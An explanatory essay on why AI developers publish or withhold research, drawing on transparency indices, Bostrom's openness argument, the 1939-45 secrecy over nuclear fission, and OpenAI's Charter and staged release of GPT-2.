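# Why AI research is kept secret or published, and how developers and states react to suspected secret programmes

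## What can be kept secret in AI research, and the reasons for doing so

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means designing and training computer systems that learn from data to do things such as write text, program and prove theorems. A few organisations build the most capable of these systems, including the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Such an organisation, whether a company or a state body, is usually called a frontier developer. Each developer must decide whether to publish a method in full, describe what a system can do while hiding how it works, or say nothing. Rivals and governments base their own plans on what they hear and what they suspect.

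Disclosure habits in AI research have changed within a decade. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) described most leading developers as open to a high degree, though not the highest, with researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and sometimes releasing the source code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 40, compared with 58 the year before. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition used new indicators and a different set of companies, but some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation had gone into training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

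### The things a developer can disclose

Bostrom treats openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices, each a matter of degree. Today the list should also include the trained model and the existence of the project.

| What | What it consists of | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | Algorithms and findings about what makes training work | Rebuild the method with their own computers and data |
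| Code | The programs that train and run a model | Skip much of the engineering |
| Data | The text, images and other material a model learns from | Train a similar model, or look for copyrighted and private material |
| Weights | The numbers a model has learned in training | Run the model at once, and modify it |
| Capabilities | Test results and expectations of further progress | Judge how far ahead the developer is |
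| Safety methods | Known risks and techniques for controlling a model | Make their own systems safer |
| Goals and governance | What the organisation wants and who decides | Judge whether its success would harm them |
| Existence of a project | The fact that the work is going on | Start watching it, or start competing |

A developer can be open about some parts of its work and secretive about others. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may still keep the data and training methods secret. In the 2025 index, three of the most influential developers of such models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 points, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Training data and computing power were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. They disclosed more about test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its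 training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so a rival may be unable to judge a model's capability even from published results.

### Bostrom's argument about tighter races

Bostrom worries about openness in science and code, but he thinks openness about safety techniques is "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. He also generally favours openness about goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in a winner's gains have less reason to cut corners on safety.

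Developers differ in their algorithms, code, data and computing power. Publishing algorithms and code removes those two differences, so more developers end up close to the front. Suppose a very advanced system needs six months of extra work on control after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead can do so only if everyone behind it also waits, which becomes less likely as the number of competitors grows. Similarly, if making a system safe makes it run a hundred times slower, only a developer with a large lead can use the safe version and stay ahead.

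The argument gives a leader the chance to be careful, but the leader may not take it. Bostrom also grants that close competition makes it harder for one small group to capture the benefits of advanced AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an ideal case with the opposite result. If all labs publish their capability findings immediately, they have no private lead to race for, though any delay in publishing brings back part of the race.

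Bostrom is undecided about whether developers should be open about their capabilities. Disclosure helps society prepare and helps a government see when to step in, but in one simple race model it makes the race more dangerous. He also considers a compromise in which a developer publishes freely now and stops when AI reaches the critical stage. Early results would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing them seems to give away little. But a policy that the developer can reverse at will "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the eventual gains, and the hope of such sharing was a main reason for openness.

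### Reasons to publish

Much of the benefit a developer gets from publishing is private. Researchers build careers on papers, and Bostrom expects the most capable young researchers to be the most drawn to publishing, because they have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that forbids publication finds it harder to recruit and may lose staff. Joint work with universities also suffers. *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (2026) describes projects that fail because the academics need a paper and the company needs exclusive control of anything that has absorbed its data.

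Publishing can also help a company commercially. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for the company behind it to build other people's innovations into its own products. Openness brought Google customers for its AI servers. A company can hurt a rival that sells access to a model by giving away one that is nearly as good. The rival then has to cut its price, while the company giving its model away loses little if it earns its money from advertising or cloud computing.

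Specialists in secure communication have argued about whether to trust secret designs since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should stay safe even if the enemy captures its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the experience of computer security to AI. Outside scrutiny finds faults that insiders miss. To limit the damage from publishing a flaw, whoever finds it tells the maker privately, then publishes after a delay that leaves time for repair. Bostrom adds that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, since their mistakes about safety are exposed less often. The lesson from security applies better to designs and safety claims than to weights. Hiding a design is a weak defence, but the weights are what the defence protects, and whoever copies them has the model.

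How much a firm can gain from published research also depends on what it already knows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They cite an experiment in which students who had already learned Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. Similarly, a firm that does its own research can tell which part of a competitor's paper matters, while a firm that has done none may be unable to use the paper at all. A firm that stays out of a field early on may never catch up.

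A published paper therefore helps close rivals far more than beginners. A company can also have good reason to do research whose results it cannot keep to itself, because the work trains its staff to use everyone else's. Doing the research builds this ability, and publishing it adds the conferences and criticism that keep staff in touch with outsiders. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group's private technical language can grow so specialised that the group no longer takes in outside ideas, and a laboratory whose staff discuss their work only with each other runs that risk.

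### Reasons to withhold

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems able to do AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Of the 20 who answered clearly when asked whether companies would release such systems, half expected companies to use them internally without releasing them, and a fifth expected a public release.

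The most common reason for not releasing a model, given in 12 of the 25 interviews, was that release would speed up competitors. In ten interviews, participants cited the shortage of computing power. A chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time, and one participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. In six, participants mentioned the spread of capabilities to others, for example by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same ability. Participants in ten interviews cited money as a reason for release, because companies that must raise billions from investors have to show products and revenue. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get these 25 interviews, and the answers were expectations about incentives, so the counts indicate only which motives insiders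 find plausible.

The value of a lead in AI is disputed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that keeps an innovation secret can hold a larger share of the market, and that the first company to enter a market can secure scarce hardware, data and staff. They also note that latecomers can benefit from the leader's research, and that some economists think latecomers often do better on balance. Companies keep research secret partly to stop latecomers from using it.

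Preventing misuse is the reason for secrecy that a company can most comfortably give in public. A model that helps defenders find software flaws also helps attackers. Bostrom doubted that developers could selectively withhold basic research, because almost every application uses the same algorithms. But a developer can test a finished model for a particular dangerous skill and withhold only that model.

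Legal risk is a less publicized reason for secrecy. Copyright holders have sued developers over training material, and Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion in 2025. A full list of training sources would give future plaintiffs much of their evidence. This may help explain why companies guard their data so closely, although Wan and colleagues do not establish the cause. The risk of theft gives companies a reason to hide their security arrangements as well as their model weights. Governments also fear that a published method will arm an adversary, and they can enforce secrecy with criminal law.

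### Signals and silence

Sometimes a developer wants to convince others that it has made a breakthrough without handing it over. An announcement isn't enough, because anyone can make one. A costly signal is an act that convinces because someone who was bluffing would lose too much by imitating it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company offers to let outside examiners test its model. A pass brings $10 million in contracts, and a failure loses $30 million in business. A company with a strong model passes 95% of the time and gains $8 million on average. A company that is bluffing passes 5% of the time and loses $28 million on average. Only the first company has a reason to make the offer, so the offer is evidence of a strong model even before anyone runs the test.

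An outsider can infer much less from silence, because a company may keep quiet to protect its lead after a success, or because it has failed and has nothing to show. Few companies publish their failures.

A laboratory's silence is hard to interpret because the inference depends on what the observer believes about the laboratory's publishing habits, which a secretive laboratory also hides. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that a rival laboratory has made a breakthrough, and the laboratory then publishes nothing for a year. If the observer thinks that successful and unsuccessful laboratories are equally likely to go quiet, the estimate stays at 20%. If the observer thinks that a successful laboratory would go quiet 90% of the time, while an unsuccessful one would usually keep publishing minor results and go quiet only 30% of the time, the estimate rises to 43% (0.18 divided by 0.42).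 If the observer thinks that successful laboratories tend to boast and go quiet only 60% of the time, against 90% for unsuccessful ones, the estimate falls to 14%.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) gives the example of academics who studied ways of copying a model by querying it. They wrote that, for several of these methods, they were "not aware of industry defense solutions". Companies may have had no defences, or they may have had good ones and kept them secret. Partial disclosure can mislead just as badly, because a company can publish true, favourable results and leave out the rest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that people without access to internal records can hardly tell when this happens.

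### Whether secrecy weakens the side that practises it

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had worked on missile nose cones and founded the Avco Everett Research Lab, thought that secrecy does the most harm to the country that practises it. In "The Weapon of Openness", Kantrowitz (1989) argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries do, even though they can read everything it publishes.

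He argued that technology improves when people try ideas and eliminate errors. Ordinary errors are easy to correct, unlike what he called "cherished errors", in which powerful people have invested money, prestige or political standing. In open science, a young outsider can attack such an error in a journal. In a secret project, the critic has to win the argument inside the hierarchy, against people who are committed to the error and control promotion. Access to secrets also becomes a source of status, and more staff conceal mistakes once they see that doing so is safe and effective.

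Kantrowitz's best example comes from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had objected to open research in the field because it might reveal to other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets could find what foreign secret agencies had missed, they could also find what the NSA had missed. Secrecy can also damage a government's credibility. *Security Classification of Information*, by Arvin Quist, a specialist in the classification of government secrets, attributes part of the American public's loss of faith in the Atomic Energy Commission to needless secrecy about fallout from bomb tests.

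The main objection to Kantrowitz's argument is that he shows that secrecy does harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefits or grows with time. Companies develop most of their products in secret, and many do well. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously collapsing. The essay offers few examples, and Kantrowitz admitted in a Reason profile, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, that he still needed to study the history of secrecy to strengthen his case.

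He can partly answer this objection, because his complaint was about work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market. Customers tell a company about mistakes in the products it sells, but they can't do this for a model that never leaves the company. The commercial success of secretive firms is therefore little evidence in favour of such a model.

In *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, prepared for a meeting the same year, the physicist Edward Teller took a middle position. He thought the government should protect precise technical details vital to national security, but only for a limited time. Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy could work briefly, before the decay sets in, if an organisation is created in an emergency and staffed by people who still have the habits of open science. His example was the scientific organisations of the Second World War.

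## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945: physicists stop publishing and race a German bomb

The wartime secrecy that Kantrowitz was willing to excuse began among physicists, before any government asked for it. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that the nucleus of a uranium atom can split when a neutron, an uncharged nuclear particle, strikes it. This splitting, or fission, releases a great deal of energy. In January 1939 nobody knew whether it also releases two or more neutrons. If it did, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

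### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and now lived in New York, had worried about chain reactions for years. The historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) traces his plan for secrecy to 1935, when Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. His British colleagues thought the physics would not work and considered secrecy alien to science. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard brought him the idea after the discovery of fission.

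Szilard described the disagreement in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen. Their colleague Isidor Rabi remarked that 10% was not a remote possibility if it meant they might die of it.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was one of the few likely to check whether fission releases neutrons. He warned of bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", and said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. In March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski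 reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to delay them. Szilard and his friends now had a detailed scheme in which authors would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper, also agreed.

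Joliot refused by cable in early April. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. A news release had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with their discovery, so they thought the important facts were already getting out in America. On 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of studying the question.

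An agreement not to publish fails as soon as one member breaks it. Once a result was in *Nature*, German physicists could read it, and any laboratory that stayed silent gave up credit without keeping the result secret. Even if ten laboratories each independently had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten did so would be only about 35%. In practice their decisions were linked, because nobody wanted to be the only one holding back.

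Szilard thought the Americans should keep withholding their results anyway. The French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He expected Joliot to eventually agree to stop publishing, since the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew the Columbia results and took this as proof of a leak, but Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

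On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this note with setting off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Secrecy would probably only have delayed these programmes, because the neutrons were easy to detect. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon once they had assembled their equipment.

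### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but publication continued in the still-neutral United States. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper calculating that a uranium-graphite reactor would probably work. He held it back, but also used it to press the government. Albert Einstein wrote, in a letter that an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, that the paper would be published unless someone held it up. The letter helped bring about another meeting of the government's uranium committee, but Szilard got only an admiral's suggestion on secrecy, which was that the physicists censor themselves.

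Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a voluntary system for withholding papers on fission. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account, an editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a subcommittee of physicists and then told the editor whether to print it. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had gone further, suggesting extra pay for young physicists, who had no reputation yet and lost most by not publishing.

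Many of these physicists had rejected secrecy a year earlier. But by June 1940 German troops were pursuing the remnants of the French army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had an easier task than Szilard. He could write to editors as a member of a national scientific committee, he needed only American journals to agree, and scientists in the countries at war had already stopped publishing.

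He was too late to stop one important paper. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported element 93, later named neptunium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. Neptunium decays into element 94, plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission, but in May Louis Turner of Princeton had sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would produce a new fissionable element. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay it, so readers of the journal could learn about neptunium but not why it mattered for a bomb.

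Other physicists could work out what had been left unpublished. Smyth mentions a letter of December 1940 in which the British physicist John Cockcroft suggested investigating plutonium. Cockcroft may have had help, since Britain and the United States had begun to exchange information by then, but the idea had stayed within Turner's circle for seven months at most.

The committee held back much more in 1941, including two papers in which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reported evidence for element 94. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces correspondence from the spring of 1946, when Tate wanted to release 18 withheld letters and articles. The Smyth report had already described plutonium in some detail, but Tate still asked for advice. The former head of the declassification committee replied that the law did not require Tate to consult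 anyone, but that a prudent editor would. Many of the papers, including Seaborg's, appeared that April, so the authors got credit about five years late.

### Graphite and heavy water

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. Graphite was far easier to get. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side.

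In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement of graphite in Heidelberg and got a much less favourable result. Germany turned to heavy water from the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway and never had enough of it. The Nuclear Museum gives the usual explanation, that Bothe's experiments led German scientists to a wrong conclusion about graphite. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

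Patrick Park and colleagues dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024). In the usual story, Bothe left air gaps between his graphite bricks and overlooked traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. But according to *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary by EPJ H, the journal that published the study, Germany and the United States were both using incorrect figures for carbon, and tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as much as Bothe. Later that year the Americans found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, from which they could make better graphite. German graphite came from coal and contained more boron. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany gave up graphite because its graphite was unsuitable.

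If they are right, the withheld figure mattered less than Weart supposed, since publishing it would not have made German graphite any purer. It might still have helped, because a German physicist who knew how few neutrons carbon itself absorbs would have had good reason to blame the impurities and look for a cleaner supply. But German physicists did not need to learn from the Americans that graphite was worth trying. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had already named very pure carbon as a suitable moderator in December 1939, according to Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*.

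Even with better graphite, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. Popp and de Klerk conclude that nobody in the German project worked on a bomb or on plutonium. Secrecy may have prevented Germany from building a working reactor, but the evidence that it prevented a German bomb is weak.

### Flerov notices the silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits on its own. The science bookseller Ptak describes how public discussion of the paper then stopped, though it was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note from Scientific Russia, he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, inferred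 that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

As with a laboratory that goes quiet, how strongly the silence pointed to a bomb project depended on how likely it was without one. Suppose a reader in Flerov's position initially thought a bomb project 20% likely, and thought such a project would silence the journals 95% of the time. If silence was only 5% likely without a project, the reader's estimate should rise to about 83%. But war also takes physicists away to work on other weapons. If that made silence 50% likely without a bomb project, the estimate should rise only to about 32%.

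Smyth's account suggests that we should take the second case seriously. So many American physicists moved into various kinds of war work that Breit's committee soon had almost no papers to review. The silence also began well before there was much to hide. By November 1941 the government had approved uranium projects worth about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Someone who made Flerov's inference in early 1941 would have believed in a large American bomb project that did not yet exist. Roosevelt's government decided to expand the work at the end of 1941, so Flerov's inference was correct by 1942.

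The censorship was public. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Stalin also had better evidence than Flerov's. In the autumn of 1941 Soviet agents in London had obtained accounts of a British study that judged a uranium bomb feasible. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a German communist working on the British project, had also begun passing on information. Flerov's letter gave Stalin a scientist's independent reasons to believe what his spies had already reported. The army did not recall Flerov from the front until 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The letter probably helped the case for a Soviet project but is unlikely to have been the main cause.

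### Fear of a German bomb

Szilard and his friends feared a German bomb from the start. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes Einstein's August 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted, as a warning about "German nuclear weapons research". In April 1940 Szilard drafted a letter to Joliot, passing on reports that Germany was preventing publication on uranium and working in secret, and asking whether this changed Joliot's mind. By the end of that month, according to Smyth, the American uranium committee had heard that much of a leading Berlin institute had moved to uranium research.

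Popp and de Klerk's study makes it possible to compare such signs with what was happening in Germany.

| Sign | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| A German physicist published an article in June 1939 comparing a uranium explosion to a volcanic eruption | He was writing about natural uranium, which cannot explode in this way, and Nazi leaders showed no interest |
| Germany banned exports of uranium compounds | Officials were collecting material for a small research group |
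| German papers on fission stopped in the autumn of 1939 | The government had stopped open publication, though it later allowed several reports into journals |
| Part of a Berlin institute moved to uranium research | The army had seized half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in January 1940, but in 1941 the armed forces drafted ten of its younger staff as soldiers |

The signs of German interest in uranium were real, and some of the reports were quite accurate, but they gave little idea of how much Germany was spending or whether it was trying to build a weapon. The German project had fewer than a hundred people, spread over 22 institutes. It cost about $2 million between 1939 and 1945, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

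Heisenberg had told the army that a bomb would need almost pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the rest. In December 1941 the army began to concentrate on weapons it could have within about nine months, and it soon handed the uranium work back to civilian bodies. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded in June 1942 that Germany would not have an atomic bomb during the war. The Americans kept racing to build a bomb before Germany, even though Germany had already decided not to compete.

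Researchers disagree about why Germany did so little. Historians have pointed to official indifference, poor management, scientific mistakes and worsening wartime conditions. Popp and de Klerk find these reasons insufficient and argue that the scientists, and even the army's weapons office, held back on purpose to avoid attracting political interest in a bomb. They infer this largely from experiments that the scientists did not attempt. Scientists who expected a bomb to take many years might have skipped the same experiments without meaning to hold back, so the argument is suggestive at best.

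The Americans had to decide without this information. Rabi's remark about the 10% chance applies here too, because even a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first was a strong reason to build one. In 1941 the British were also increasingly confident that a bomb would work. It was reasonable at the time to act on the suspicion, although it was exaggerated.

That reasoning no longer applied by the end of 1944. In November, the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to look for the German project, reached Strasbourg and found the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers. These indicated that Germany did not have a bomb or even a working reactor. The Manhattan Project continued. Its factories were already running, the United States was still at war with Japan, and officials expected the bomb to matter in dealings with the Soviet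 Union after the war.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern argues that the project's leaders should have stopped at this point to ask what winning would achieve, since an American bomb was bound to make other countries want one. He says little about the war with Japan, which was a separate reason to continue. But he is right that a project begun for fear of a German bomb continued for other reasons after that danger had largely gone.

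Szilard had second thoughts, and in 1945 he organised a petition asking President Truman to consider the moral questions the bomb raised. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made every effort to keep the petition from reaching Truman. Szilard could not publish his argument, so he had to send it through the hierarchy he was criticising, which is close to the situation Kantrowitz warned about.

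### What espionage did for the Soviet Union

American secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany, but the Soviet Union did the most to breach it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates, from histories of Soviet intelligence, that spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fuchs moved from Britain to the Manhattan Project and kept spying. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist there, volunteered to spy for the Soviets at 19. He was a communist, and he also thought the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so nobody could use it for blackmail at a peace conference.

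The most valuable information was the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins. The Soviets received the design from two spies and copied it for their first bomb, which they tested in 1949. Having two sources mattered because the Soviet project's leaders feared the design might be American disinformation, and they had reason to expect execution if the test failed. The design also helped them cope with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, since the Western allies had bought up much of the world's supply. The ore the Soviets had was better suited to making plutonium than to separating uranium-235.

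The United States also helped the Soviets by publishing the Smyth report in August 1945, days after bombing Hiroshima. It did so partly to make clear what former staff could and could not discuss. The report left out many technical details, but the Soviets used it as a guide to which problems they had to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely saved the Soviet Union time, but that the country could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. The time saved is hard to estimate because Soviet scientists also had the Smyth report and knew that a bomb worked, so the effect of the stolen documents cannot be isolated. Even a short gain could have mattered in the first years of the Cold War.

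### How far the comparison with AI goes

Joliot's objections would make sense to an AI company today. He feared that rivals would publish first, which would make it harder for his group to raise money for a commercial technology. He also doubted that everyone who mattered would join. American AI developers who agreed to withhold a dangerous method would have the same doubts about each other and about developers abroad.

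Breit's arrangement for credit could also work in AI. A journal could record the date of a sensitive paper and print it years later. That would suit a researcher who wants credit for being first, but it wouldn't much help a company that wants to sell a product now.

Controlling who publishes would be much harder in AI than it was in fission research. In the spring of 1939 only two groups were doing the decisive experiment, and one editor could stop most American papers. Thousands of AI researchers can post their work online without asking an editor. Employers can now enforce secrecy more easily than journals can, because only a few organisations can pay for the largest training runs.

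The physicists' censorship also depended on the war. The profession balked at it in 1939 but accepted it once France was falling. AI companies mostly compete in peacetime and have commercial reasons for secrecy, so it is harder to infer a secret programme, as Flerov did, when one of them stops publishing.

Governments can restrict the sale of advanced computer chips, much as the Western allies tried to control uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that controls on materials and information support each other, since the stolen plutonium design made the Soviet ore shortage less of an obstacle. It also argues that stolen ideas will matter more if AI progress depends on new algorithms than if it comes mainly from larger training runs. The Soviets had a bomb design but still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run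 the model with far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

The Americans learned how far the German project had got because their armies captured the sites where Germans worked on it. In peacetime a government has no such access to a foreign AI laboratory. If it starts a national project out of fear of a rival, as some Americans now propose under the Manhattan Project's name, it may not find out for many years how advanced the rival was.

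## OpenAI, 2018 to 2023: from a delayed language model to an undisclosed one

AI companies also have trouble finding out how advanced a rival is, and in 2018 OpenAI made a public promise that depended on knowing this. The two models that tested OpenAI's ideas about openness, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), are far weaker than the systems of 2026.

### The Charter of 2018

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, has said that he chose its name because he wanted a transparent laboratory that published all its research (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI was already more guarded in its 2018 Charter, where it said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

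OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

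To keep this promise, OpenAI has to know how close the other project is to AGI and how careful it is, and a secretive project hides both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI sees a 10% chance that a quiet rival is nearly there, and that such a rival has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years if it is nearly there and a 5% chance if it isn't. OpenAI's overall estimate is then 11.5% (7% plus 4.5%), far below the 50% that triggers the promise. To reach 50%, OpenAI would have to be about 70% sure that the rival was nearly there. If the rival really is that close, OpenAI keeps competing in exactly the situation the promise was meant for, without breaking its word.

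The rival could tell OpenAI, but it would have a motive to exaggerate, because convincing OpenAI would turn a competitor into a helper. OpenAI would therefore want proof. Showing the model to OpenAI's engineers might provide it, but if the talks then failed, the rival would have given away some of its lead.

Computing power offers some evidence about a rival that doesn't depend on the rival's word. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that large-scale AI development often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It suggests using public information about these resources to estimate what a developer can do. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the number of chips doesn't show how careful the developer is.

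OpenAI would also have a stake in its judgement of a rival. It did not define "value-aligned", and elsewhere in the Charter it said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence on the outcome. That belief gave it a reason to decide that the rival wasn't careful enough.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had about 1.5 billion weights (parameters). Its writing was fluent but unreliable. On familiar topics GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

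OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It also quotes the Charter's forecast about publishing and calls the decision an experiment. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

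In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions over time and watch the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

These parameter counts come from OpenAI's August announcement, *GPT-2* (2019). The company's earlier posts gave 117, 345 and 762 million for the first three versions. Synced (2019) reported the final release the same day.

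Before each step, OpenAI considered how easily people could use the next version, whether others were about to publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. It also gave the unreleased models to outside partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists. Researchers at the University of Oregon tested for bias, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect text the model produced after further training.

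By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Some developers had copied OpenAI's caution. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of Grover, a model they had built to write fake news to study how to detect it. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator.

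Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same and that partial publication was futile.

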